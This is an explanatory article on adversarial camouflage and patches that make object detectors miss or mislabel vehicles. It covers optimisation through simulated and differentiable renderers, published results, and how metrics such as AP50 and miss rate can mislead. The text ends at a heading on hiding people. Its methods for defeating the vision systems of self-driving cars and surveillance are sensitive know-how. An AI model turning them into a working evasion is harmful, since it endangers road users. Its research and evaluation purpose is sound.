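# Adversarial camouflage: changing the surface or shape of 3D objects so that detectors miss them

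## How a detector finds an object, and what counts as hiding from it

Adversarial camouflage is a coloured pattern that covers most or all of an object's surface and causes a machine-learning detector to miss the object or give it the wrong label. A computer produces the pattern by repeatedly testing it against a detector and adjusting the colours after each test. Researchers have tried it on vehicles, clothing and objects in the road. Other work changes the object's shape instead of its colours. Both methods matter because self-driving cars and surveillance systems depend on detectors to find vehicles and people.

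### From an image to a list of objects

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detected objects. Each entry has a label such as "car", a rectangle around the object (the bounding box) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLO v2 is an old detector, but its design is simple enough to follow with numbers, which *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) provides.

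YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes whatever the image shows. For each candidate, the network computes a position and size, the probability that the box contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The box's score is the object probability multiplied by the probability of the most likely class. For example, a box that is 90% likely to contain an object, and whose contents are 80% likely to be a car, scores 0.72. The detector then discards every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold, which removes most of the candidates.

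Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same car. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and then moves on to the next-highest-scoring box left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

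Faster R-CNN instead works in two stages. The first proposes regions likely to contain an object, and the second labels them. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), both designs produce a large set of scored candidates before removing duplicates. Some recent detectors skip this last step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two output branches, one that still needs duplicates removed and one trained to give a single box per object.

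Whether an object counts as hidden depends on the score threshold, which has no fixed value. The default in YOLO v2 is 0.25, while Eykholt and colleagues ran their experiments at 0.1, which makes hiding harder. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, mention a video system that keeps only boxes above 0.8. A car that scores 0.3 would therefore be detected at YOLO v2's default threshold but missed by the video system.

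### Classifiers and detectors

Unlike a detector, a classifier only labels an image already cropped to one object. It can't return "nothing" unless that is one of its labels.

The difference caused a dispute in 2017. A group that included Evtimov and Eykholt had covered stop signs with posters and stickers that made a classifier misread them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos and found that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They suspected that the attack had worked on the classifier because it received each sign already cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to find its own box, which rarely fits the object exactly, so the pattern's position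 and size within the box vary. Pixels outside the box can also affect the result.

Their paper also claimed that there was no evidence of any physical object that could fool a detector, but Eykholt and colleagues produced some within a year. They adapted the stop-sign method to detectors, and YOLO v2 then failed to recognise the sign in over 85% of video frames in a laboratory. Outdoors the figure was 72.5% for a poster over the whole sign and 63.5% for stickers. They had simulated many more sizes and positions of the sign and changed the goal of the optimisation. Lowering one label's probability is enough to fool a classifier, but YOLO v2 detects a stop sign if even one box in one cell scores above the threshold, so the attack has to push the stop-sign score below it in every box of every cell.

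### Adversarial examples, in pixels and in paint

Both kinds of stop sign are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) write this as a formula in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. Let *x* be an image, *f* a network with internal numbers (weights) *θ*, and *y* the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*.

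Attackers usually use gradients to search for *δ*. Because a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, an attacker can calculate how much the "car" score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these values for all the pixels. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculation, but adjusts the weights instead of the image. Since an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a large drop in the score.

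In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's structure and weights, which are needed to calculate the gradient directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit images and see the detector's outputs. One option is then to attack a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the real target, which researchers call transfer. Eykholt and colleagues optimised the stop-sign posters against YOLO v2, and the attack transferred unevenly to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

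So far *δ* has been a change to pixels, which an attacker can make only with access to the image after the camera has taken it and before the detector receives it. Changing the object itself requires no such access, but the lens, the sensor and changes in distance, angle and light all distort the pattern (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*). Faint alterations tend to be lost, so a physical pattern has to be strong enough for a camera to record, and people can usually see it as well. It also has to work in photographs the attacker hasn't seen, whereas an attacker changing pixels can fit the changes to one known image.

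### Patches, camouflage and shapes

An adversarial patch is a flat printed image on a small part of an object or scene, optimised to mislead a model. Adversarial camouflage is a texture over most or all of an object's surface, optimised to make a detector miss or mislabel the object. A well-known forerunner is a 3D-printed toy turtle whose surface pattern led a classifier to label it a rifle. An adversarial shape is an object whose geometry, rather than colour, misleads the model. Such shapes matter most for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

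Designing adversarial camouflage or shapes requires a 3D model of the object, such as a car. The car's body is modelled as a mesh, a large number of points (vertices) joined into small flat triangles (faces). Its colour comes from a texture, which is a flat image. A UV map records which point of the image, given by its horizontal (U) and vertical (V) position, lands on which point of the body. The left door, for example, takes up one region of the image and the roof another. A renderer is a program that combines the mesh, texture, lighting and camera position into a picture of the car. If someone repaints the door's region of the texture, the new colours appear at the right angle and size in every rendered view that shows the door. A differentiable renderer can also calculate how each pixel of the picture would change if the texture or shape changed, which extends the gradient from the picture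 back to the texture or shape.

The UV map also helps when applying a camouflage pattern to a real object. For *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a team printed its camouflage in the flat UV layout and stuck it to a full-size Audi. For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed film. Their texture came from a 3D model of a different car, so they had to match parts such as the bonnet and doors between the two UV maps, rescale each region and blend the seams. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

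### Three results that papers often merge

The camouflage had three different effects in the photographs of that Peugeot. In some, the detector drew no box. In others, it drew a box with the wrong label ("vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase" at ground level, and "snowboard" or "bottle" from a drone). In still others, it labelled the car correctly but with a lower score, in one case 0.74 compared with 0.90 for the plain car.

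How much a missing box, a wrong label or a lower confidence score matters depends on the system that uses the detector's output. Without a box, the rest of the system gets no information from the detector about the object. A car labeled "suitcase" is left out of a vehicle count, but a driving system that brakes for any obstacle could still brake for it. Some of the wrong labels at ground level were "truck" or "bus", which hardly hide a car in traffic. A drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.74 doesn't change the final list of detections when the threshold is 0.25, and Di and colleagues count such cases as failed attacks.

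A lower score matters only once it crosses the threshold, so a result that counts as a success in one paper can be a failure by the rules of another. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a test of printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles, photographed from above. The only physical success in that test was a vehicle whose score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. That vehicle would still count as detected at the threshold Di and colleagues used.

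### Miss rate, attack success rate and AP50

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector does not report at a given threshold. Suppose a detector is tested on 200 photographs of a plain car and 200 of the same car in camouflage, taken from the same positions, with one car in each. If it misses the plain car in 8 photographs and the camouflaged car in 34, the miss rates are 4% and 17%. A correct detection normally needs the correct label, so a car labeled "vase" counts as a miss, as does a car with no box.

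The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal, but papers define the trials differently. The test with the Audi counts only vehicles that the detector found in clean paint, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses them in camouflage. In the example, this rule excludes the 8 photographs in which the detector missed the plain car, leaving 192. If the detector also missed the camouflaged car at those 8 positions, 26 of the 34 misses are new and the success rate is 13.5%. If it found the camouflaged car at all 8, all 34 misses are new and the rate is 17.7%. The miss rates are the same in both cases, so calculating the success rate also requires knowing in which photographs the detector missed the car.

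Matched pairs of photographs solve this, but they are hard to get outdoors. Di and colleagues needed about a week to print and fit the film, so they report totals for each set instead of a success rate. The decal study did have matched pairs, but only a few. All 21 pairs in its main group counted as attackable, and the attack failed on every one. The paper still gives 0.133 as the upper bound on the true success rate, because 21 failures in a row do not rule out an attack that works one time in ten.

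Many papers give neither figure and report AP50 instead. AP stands for average precision, and the 50 means that a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least one half. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. At any threshold, precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, or 1 minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP50 is the area under that curve.

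AP50 therefore covers all thresholds, including ones far lower than anybody would use on a road. It depends on the order of the scores, not on their size. Oksuz and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that changing the scores to any other values, even 0.01, would leave AP the same as long as their order didn't change. A false box lowers AP when it ranks above correct ones. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten objects and ten predictions, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false box has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest.

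Suppose that 22 of the 34 missed cars still have a correct box, with scores between 0.05 and 0.24, that the other 12 have none, and that no false box ranks above a correct one. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 recovers the 22 cars, so recall rises to 188 out of 200 and AP50 is 94%. If 6 of the 8 missed plain cars also have low-scoring correct boxes, AP50 for the plain car is 99%. The camouflage therefore more than quadruples the misses at the 0.25 threshold but lowers AP50 by five points.

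These invented numbers are close to real ones. Di and colleagues found that, with YOLOv5 on the Peugeot, the miss rate rose from 3.87% to 17.00% while AP50 fell from 98.80% to 94.06%. The area under a precision-recall curve that ended at 83% recall could not be 94%, so the AP50 figure must include boxes that scored too low to count as detections in the miss rate. The same gap appears without camouflage. Another detector, SSD, had an AP50 of 99.50% on the plain car but missed it in 14.10% of cases.

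The two measures can support opposite conclusions about whether an attack worked. With the camouflage on, Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell from 97.40% to 92.00%, which suggests success, but its miss rate also fell, from 13.60% to 10.40%. Di and colleagues attribute this to the detector's high starting miss rate, its architecture and the week between the two sets of photographs. Chance may also have contributed, because if the 394 photographs were split about equally between the sets, a difference of three points is roughly six pictures.

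A large fall in AP50 is harder to explain away. *R-PGA* (2026) reports that YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 0.9131 to 0.2840 for a camouflaged 1:24 model car, averaged over three lighting conditions. To know how often YOLOv3 would have missed the car at a threshold of 0.25, we would need the individual scores.

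## How a texture is optimised through a simulated camera

The camouflage on that model car began in a simulation, like nearly all adversarial vehicle camouflage. The detector processes only computer-generated images of the car until the texture is ready to print.

### The loop

The texture starts as random colours or as the car's ordinary paint. Each pass through the loop then has five steps:

1. The program picks a camera angle, a distance, lighting conditions and a background at random.
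2. A renderer draws the car in that scene with the current texture.
3. The detector processes the picture and returns its boxes and scores.
4. A formula called the loss turns this output into a single number, which is high if the detector finds the car and low if it doesn't.
5. The program calculates the gradient of the loss for every colour in the texture and changes each colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

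A run is long: *R-PGA* uses 20,000 passes with eight pictures each, or 160,000 pictures in all.

Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, calculate the loss as −log(1 − *s*), where *s* is the car's highest score in any box. They use the highest score because one remaining box is enough for a detection. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, a score of 0.3 gives 0.36, and a score of 0 gives 0.

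The last step depends on the renderer. The detector's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, but changing the texture also requires knowing which texture points produced that pixel. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) reduced this to simple arithmetic in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For a fixed pose and lighting, a basic renderer computes each pixel as a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant. The whole picture is then *Mx* + *b*, where *x* is the list of texture colours, *M* holds the weights, and *b* is everything that does not depend on the texture, such as the background.

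Suppose a pixel on the door takes 70% of its colour from one texture point and 30% from the point beside it. If brightening the pixel by one unit raises the loss by 0.02, the pixel adds 0.014 to the first point's gradient and 0.006 to the second's. Both points also affect other pixels, in this picture and others in the batch, so the program adds up the contributions before it changes the texture.

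### Expectation over transformation

A pattern optimised for one picture often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with this. Instead of the loss in one picture, the program minimises the average loss over many sampled views, distances and lighting conditions. For camouflage, the objective is:

minimise over *T*: E[ *L*( *f*( *R*(*T*, *c*) ), *y* ) ], with *c* drawn from *C*

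Here *T* is the texture, and *c* is one configuration of camera angle, distance, lighting and background. *C* is the range of configurations the designer has chosen and how often each occurs. *R*(*T*, *c*) is the rendered picture, *f* is the detector, *y* is the correct answer (a car, at a known position), and *L* is the loss. E is the expected value, or average, over *C*.

The program can't render every possible configuration, so on each pass it estimates the average over them from a small random batch. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 pictures. Because new poses took a lot of computing time, the team reused up to 80% of each batch and added at least eight new poses.

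They weren't trying to hide anything. They wanted a classifier to give an object a particular wrong label while the object still looked much the same to a person. They therefore maximised

E[ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

where *x* is the original texture, *x*′ is the altered one, and *t* is a random transformation that renders the object in some pose. *P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x*′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label *y*ₜ. The distance *d* measures the colour difference between the two rendered pictures, on a scale that roughly matches human vision, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts.

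In simulation, the researchers made 200 textures, with 20 target labels for each of ten objects. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses, although some textures did far worse. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso". Both labels were picked at random. For these prints, they also simulated camera noise, changes in brightness and the printer's colour errors.

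They photographed each print 100 times from various angles. The classifier, InceptionV3, labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16 and recognised it in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Because the attack was on a classifier, the experiment doesn't show whether a detector would have missed the turtle.

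Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger pattern. Designers of vehicle camouflage usually don't need the object to look unchanged, so they can use much stronger colours.

### A low average does not always hide the car

EOT minimises an average, but a detector compares each score with a threshold. The difference shows up even with three views. Suppose the plain car scores 0.9 in each of them, and an attacker has to choose between textures A and B:

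| Texture | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean score | Views hidden at threshold 0.25 | Views hidden at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.617 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

An optimiser that minimises the mean score selects B. At a threshold of 0.5 this is the right choice, because B hides the car in all three views, while A hides it in only one. At 0.25, B hides it in none, so A is better.

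B's advantage is even larger under the logarithmic loss, which averages 1.55 for A and 0.36 for B, because −log(1 − *s*) rises steeply as a score approaches 1. The optimiser therefore reduces the loss most by lowering scores in views where they are close to 1, and reduces it little by pushing a score of 0.3 below 0.25. The objective doesn't include the threshold, so a low average loss doesn't show how often the car is hidden.

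### Working without a gradient

Most researchers generate and test vehicle camouflage in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. It renders realistic streets with shadows, reflections, fog and changing sunlight. However, it can't calculate how a pixel would change if the texture changed, so the detector's output can't be traced back through the image to update the texture, which is the last step of the loop. Most methods developed since 2019 are attempts to get around this problem.

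*CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) trains a substitute network to estimate the detection score that the simulator and detector together would give a vehicle painted with a given camouflage pattern. Unlike CARLA, this network has a gradient. The method alternates between training the network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. Zhang et al. report that their pattern hid a vehicle from detectors in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

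However, the substitute predicts the combined effect of the paint, light, camera and detector without rendering the car. Errors in that prediction can make a pattern appear to work when it doesn't hide the car in the simulator.

A year later, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) used no gradients in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*. Their program tries a pattern on the car in CARLA, runs the detector, and uses the scores to choose which patterns to try next. Every trial uses the full simulator, so no rendering detail is lost, and there is no network to train. But each trial produces only a score, which doesn't show which colours to change, so the search is practical only for a small number of colours.

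The Enlarge-and-Repeat method searches for a small pattern, enlarges it into a mosaic of coloured squares and repeats it over the whole vehicle. A pattern of 16 by 16 squares, for example, has 768 colour values to choose, while a texture of 2,048 by 2,048 points has more than 12 million. The drawback is that the door and the roof have to carry the same pattern.

Suryanto and colleagues consider both *CAMOU* and this search inevitably weaker than attacks that can use a gradient. Tests of any such pattern also need to compare it with random colours, because these alone can lower a detector's scores.

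### Mesh renderers

Later methods mostly use differentiable renderers. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes one that first finds the triangles that affect each pixel, a step called rasterisation, and then computes the pixel's colour. In an ordinary renderer, each pixel shows only the nearest triangle, so its colour jumps when a triangle's edge moves across it, and there is no useful gradient at the jump.

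Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, replaced the missing gradient with an approximation, so that a program could adjust a mesh by comparing pictures. According to *Soft Rasterizer* (2019), this approximation provides no gradient for triangles hidden behind others, or for moving a triangle closer to the camera or further away.

These gaps matter for attacks that change an object's shape, such as MeshAdv, but much less for camouflage. Repainting a car does not move the edges of its triangles, so for each camera position the same texture points still determine the same pixels, as in the formula *Mx* + *b*.

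Lighting is a bigger problem for camouflage. Kato's renderer takes the mesh, the texture and the camera position, and lights the car with its own simple light source. It requires no training, but it doesn't model the weather or the street around the car. FCA, a 2022 method that covers the whole vehicle, uses this renderer and pastes the result onto a background from CARLA. The car can look brightly lit in a dark street, with no proper shadow beneath it, and the optimiser adapts the texture to these unrealistic images.

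Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (*RAUCA*, 2024) compared FCA with a plain car and a random texture in CARLA, under 16 combinations of sunlight and fog. YOLOv3's AP50 was 0.700 for the plain car, 0.623 for the random texture and 0.555 for FCA. They attribute FCA's small lead over the random texture to the renderer, and one of their later experiments supports this.

### Learning the light from the simulator

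*DTA* combines CARLA's realistic lighting with a usable gradient by training a network to repaint CARLA's pictures. The network receives a picture of a car in one flat colour, cut out of its background, and a new colour for the car. It learns to produce the picture that CARLA would have drawn in that colour. Suryanto and colleagues made the training pictures by rendering the same scenes with cars in many random colours.

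The network uses the original picture to compute four maps of how the scene alters the paint at each pixel. It applies these maps to the new colour by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the maps might halve the brightness of any paint in a shaded area and leave the windscreen as glass whatever the paint. The part of the network that computes the maps never receives the new colour, which stops it from memorising particular colours. After training, the attacker replaces the flat colour with a pattern and sends the gradient back through the network.

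Training on flat colours avoids errors in placing a pattern on the car, but it also prevents the network from learning where a pattern should go. *DTA* therefore handles placement separately. It shifts, enlarges and rotates a square pattern to suit the camera angle, then repeats it across the car's outline. The result roughly fits large flat panels but does not follow curved bodywork. Suryanto and colleagues add random errors to the angle during optimisation so that the finished pattern can tolerate some misplacement. Their follow-up, *ACTIVE* (Suryanto et al., 2023), uses a more accurate projection called triplanar mapping.

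In Zhou and colleagues' comparison across 16 weather conditions, *DTA* lowered YOLOv3's AP50 to 0.507, compared with 0.555 for FCA. Better lighting may explain the improvement, but the two methods also differ in their patterns and losses.

In *RAUCA*, Zhou and colleagues kept the learned lighting but returned to a UV map for placing the texture. Kato's renderer draws the textured mesh from the camera's viewpoint. A neural network takes a CARLA picture of a white car in the same position and produces two maps of the lighting and weather. The program multiplies the rendered car by one map and adds the other. The network only has to learn the effects of the surroundings, because the mesh renderer already handles the car's shape and the pattern's position.

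They trained this network on 69,120 pictures covering four heights of the sun and four densities of fog. A distant car fills so few pixels that errors on it hardly affect the training, so they gave more weight to cars that appear small in the picture. This reduced the rendering error by about 23% at the longest camera distance and 10% at the shortest.

Their most useful experiment separates the effect of the renderer from that of the weather data. It gives YOLOv3's AP50 for four versions of the camouflage (lower is better for the attacker):

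| Pictures used for optimisation | Kato's renderer alone | With learned lighting |
|---|---|---|
| One weather condition | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Sixteen weather conditions | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Adding more weather conditions helped only when the renderer could apply them to the car. With Kato's renderer alone, the added fog and darkness appeared in the background but not on the car, so the car stood out even more and the camouflage became slightly worse. A wider range of conditions in the EOT average therefore does not automatically make the camouflage more robust, because the conditions also have to look realistic.

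On the same test pictures, *RAUCA* scored 0.304, compared with 0.439 for *ACTIVE*, the best of the earlier methods. It also lowered AP50 from 0.814 to 0.369 in 16 weather conditions that Zhou and colleagues had not used in optimisation.

They then printed the camouflage for 1:12 model cars and took 552 photographs of each. AP50 averaged 0.770 for the plain car, 0.231 for *ACTIVE* and 0.195 for *RAUCA*. *RAUCA*'s advantage was clear at night (0.137 against 0.242). In fog from a smoke machine, however, it scored 0.200, slightly worse than *DTA* (0.158) and *ACTIVE* (0.163), neither of which was optimised with varied weather. It still did much better than FCA (0.473). Zhou and colleagues say they could not keep the fog equally dense for every car. The fog test used only 120 photographs per car, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives little support to the claim that simulated fog prepares a texture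 for real fog.

The lighting model also can't reproduce the colour that one painted panel casts on another. It multiplies and adds at each pixel, which can reproduce shade, haze and bright highlights, but the result depends only on the paint at that pixel.

### Two renderers in one picture

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses two renderers and doesn't train a network. Its method, PAV-Camou, camouflages only part of the car. CARLA draws the surroundings and the uncovered parts of the car, such as the windows and wheels, while PyTorch3D draws the camouflaged panels from the same position. A mask joins the two pictures. Only the panels need a gradient, so CARLA can draw everything else in advance.

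The detector responds to the whole car, so if the windows and wheels look artificial during optimisation, the texture is fitted to scores that a real car would not produce. PAV-Camou removes this problem for the uncovered parts, but the camouflaged panels still have PyTorch3D's simplified lighting. To compensate, Liu and colleagues randomly vary the panels' brightness and contrast.

They also reworked the UV map, which is poor in many 3D models. A poor map stretches the pattern in one place and squeezes it in another, so the printed version doesn't match the rendered one. Starting from the centre of each surface, they adjusted the map point by point until the modelling software showed as little distortion as possible. Some always remains, because a curved surface can't lie flat.

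For the physical test, they put the camouflage on a 1:20 Chevrolet Impala, filmed it on a turntable, and counted the video frames in which a detector found the car. They also tested versions that lacked one of the two improvements:

| Version | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Full method | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% |
| PyTorch3D only | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% |
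| Original UV map | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |

Both steps seem to matter a lot. Without either one, YOLOv3 detected the camouflaged car more often than the plain one. But even the full method had only a modest effect against SSD.

The percentages in the table are less precise than they look. Each matches a whole number of frames out of 88, so each is probably based on 88 frames. If so, Faster R-CNN found the fully camouflaged car in 8 frames and the PyTorch3D-only version in 44. The gap is large, but the frames show a single model car on a turntable, and neighbouring frames look much alike. One badly fitted print could affect a whole row.

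### Rebuilding the car from photographs

All these methods start from a 3D model made by a designer. PGA, a 2025 method that *R-PGA* extends, instead reconstructs the car and its surroundings from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, size, direction, opacity and colour. To draw a picture, the renderer projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a blurred spot and blends the overlapping spots.

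Each part of this calculation has a gradient, so the program can adjust the ellipsoids until their pictures match the photographs, and can later change their colours to mislead a detector. An attacker does not need a ready-made mesh or a simulator.

Standard Gaussian splatting lets an ellipsoid's colour depend on the viewing direction so that it can capture reflections. This is a problem for camouflage because an optimiser can make the same spot on a car door red from the left and green from the right. Both views may lower the detector's score, but ordinary printed film can't change colour this way. PGA also keeps the lighting from the original photographs, so it can't simulate the same car at dusk or in fog.

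*R-PGA* represents the car's surface colour separately from the lighting. Each ellipsoid has an underlying colour that is the same from every direction, and values for how rough it is, how metallic it is and which way its surface faces. The renderer combines these with a picture of the surrounding light to calculate how the car would look. The attack changes only the underlying colour, which is the part a printer can reproduce.

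The same approach failed for whole outdoor scenes because the edges appeared in too few photographs. *R-PGA* therefore reconstructs only the car this way and relights the background with an image-generating network. That network learned about light from the CARLA simulator, so *R-PGA* still depends partly on simulation.

*R-PGA* also changes how EOT samples its views. It maps the failures of three earlier methods and finds that they cluster at similar camera angles, whatever the pattern. It attributes this to the car's shape and the parts the camouflage leaves uncovered. With ordinary EOT, the easier angles dominate the early updates, and the optimisation can converge before it solves the difficult ones.

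Its remedy is to group the configurations and keep a difficulty score *s* for each group, a running average of past losses. The program then picks groups with a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*τ*), with *τ* set to 1. For texture A from the earlier example, with the detector's score as the loss and up-to-date difficulty scores, the program would have an 18% chance of picking the view where A already works and a 41% chance of picking each of the other two, instead of a one-in-three chance for each.

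*R-PGA* describes this as equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The equivalence is exact only if the difficulty scores equal the current losses, but the scores are running averages, which lag behind. The effect is also fairly mild, because if each loss lies between 0 and 1, the hardest group can be sampled at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest once the starting values have faded from the averages.

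The team tested its texture and earlier ones in CARLA, with YOLOv3 as the detector under direct attack and five others to measure transfer. Each texture appeared in 4,320 pictures covering six weather conditions, four distances and camera angles from ground level to directly overhead. These are some of the AP50 results:

| Method | How it renders the car | YOLOv3 | Average of all six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
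| Plain car | – | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| FCA | Mesh renderer | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| DTA | Learned network | 0.346 | 0.324 |
| RAUCA | Mesh renderer with learned lighting | 0.187 | 0.226 |
| PGA | Gaussian splatting | 0.032 | 0.157 |
| R-PGA | Gaussian splatting with relighting | 0.023 | 0.068 |

The order fits the idea that more realistic rendering produces better camouflage, but the methods also differ in their losses and the views they used. A later version of *RAUCA*, which still uses a mesh, beat PGA with an average of 0.133, so Gaussian splatting alone does not guarantee an advantage. PGA and *R-PGA* are almost equal against YOLOv3, and nearly all of the improvement is against the other detectors.

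YOLOv3's AP50 started at only 0.525 for the plain car, probably because half of the camera angles were 50 degrees or steeper. One detector classified a car seen from above as a mobile phone. Liu and colleagues found that detection of ordinary cars dropped quickly above 45 degrees and left those views out of their own tests.

*R-PGA* built its 3D car for this test from CARLA pictures instead of photographs to keep the comparison fair, so the results don't measure the benefit of starting from a real car. It also tested the other parts of the method by removing them one at a time. The average AP50 rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without relighting, 0.107 without the separate treatment of the background, and 0.097 without the new sampling.

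The results were closer in the test on the 1:24 model car. *R-PGA* names the later version of *RAUCA* as its strongest competitor, with an AP50 of 0.345 against its own 0.284, but *ACTIVE* scored 0.328 in the same test, which cuts the lead from 0.061 to 0.044. Light still affected the relightable texture: AP50 was 0.185 in normal light, 0.303 in strong light and 0.364 in low light. The gap between normal and low light was slightly smaller for *ACTIVE*, which has no relighting. The team did not include PGA in this test, so we don't know how much relighting improved the printed camouflage.

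Results for the same method also vary widely between teams. *DTA* lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 0.770 to 0.339 on the 1:12 cars of Zhou and colleagues, but only from 0.913 to 0.833 on the 1:24 car. The car, the printing, the camera angles and the light all differed. The two drops differ by about 0.35, much more than the 0.044 that separates the two best methods on the 1:24 car.

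## What a printed patch can hide and what a whole surface can hide

Camouflage for a whole car requires a 3D model, a simulator and a large print job, whereas a patch is a single flat print. The main reason for the extra work is that a camera can see a flat patch only from some directions, and the patch looks smaller from further away.

### How large a patch looks to a camera

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) uses the standard formula for a simple camera. A point *X* metres to one side of the line of sight and *Z* metres in front of the camera appears *f* · *X*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 1 m wide that faces the camera spans 100 pixels at 10 m and 20 pixels at 50 m.

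Turning the patch away from the camera multiplies its apparent width by the cosine of the angle, an effect called foreshortening. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so at that angle the patch spans 50 pixels at 10 m and 10 pixels at 50 m. At 90 degrees only its edge is visible, and beyond that the patch is on the far side of the object.

On a car, other panels turn towards the camera as the door turns away. The table gives approximate widths in pixels for a box-shaped car, 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with a 1 m patch on its door. The widths are calculated as if every part of the car were equally far from the camera.

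| Car turned from side-on by | Patch at 10 m | Body at 10 m | Patch at 50 m | Body at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 450 | 20 | 90 |
| 60° | 50 | 381 | 10 | 76 |
| 90° | 0 | 180 | 0 | 36 |

At 60 degrees and 10 m, the side of the car contributes 225 pixels and the front or rear another 156. A full texture covers most of both. It is also less affected by obstacles, since a lamp post or a parked car can block the whole patch but only part of the body.

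Real panels are curved, so the viewing angle varies across them, and part of a pattern can curve out of sight while the rest still faces the camera. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) tested a logo on a 3D model of a body, optimising it for views within 10 degrees of head-on. The logo's success against YOLOv2 fell steadily outside that range, and the attack failed at 50 degrees, where part of the logo was out of sight. The narrow range of training views probably explains some of this decline.

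Lennon and colleagues tested how much it helps to optimise a patch over a wider range of viewing angles. They digitally inserted patches into photographs to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. For the five easiest labels, optimising over angles up to 60 degrees, rather than only head-on, raised the average success rate across a 180-degree range from 0.34 to 0.52. Success still dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and was zero in almost every case by 70, although a patch viewed at 70 degrees appears a third as wide as it does head-on.

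When the patch was instead rotated in its own plane, like a crooked picture on a wall, training on all rotations raised the average for the five easiest labels from 0.08 to 0.81. Expectation over transformation can therefore prepare a pattern for rotation, which keeps all its detail, but it can't restore detail that foreshortening removes. The exact cutoff may differ for detectors, because hiding an object is a different task from forcing one particular wrong label.

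*Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) found that changing the viewing angle could remove most of a patch's effect. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) describes earlier research in which a patch optimised against a single-view detector did poorly against one that combined several views. It also describes a car fitted with pattern-changing screens, which its designers considered more effective across several views than a fixed patch.

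### A patch that hides a person

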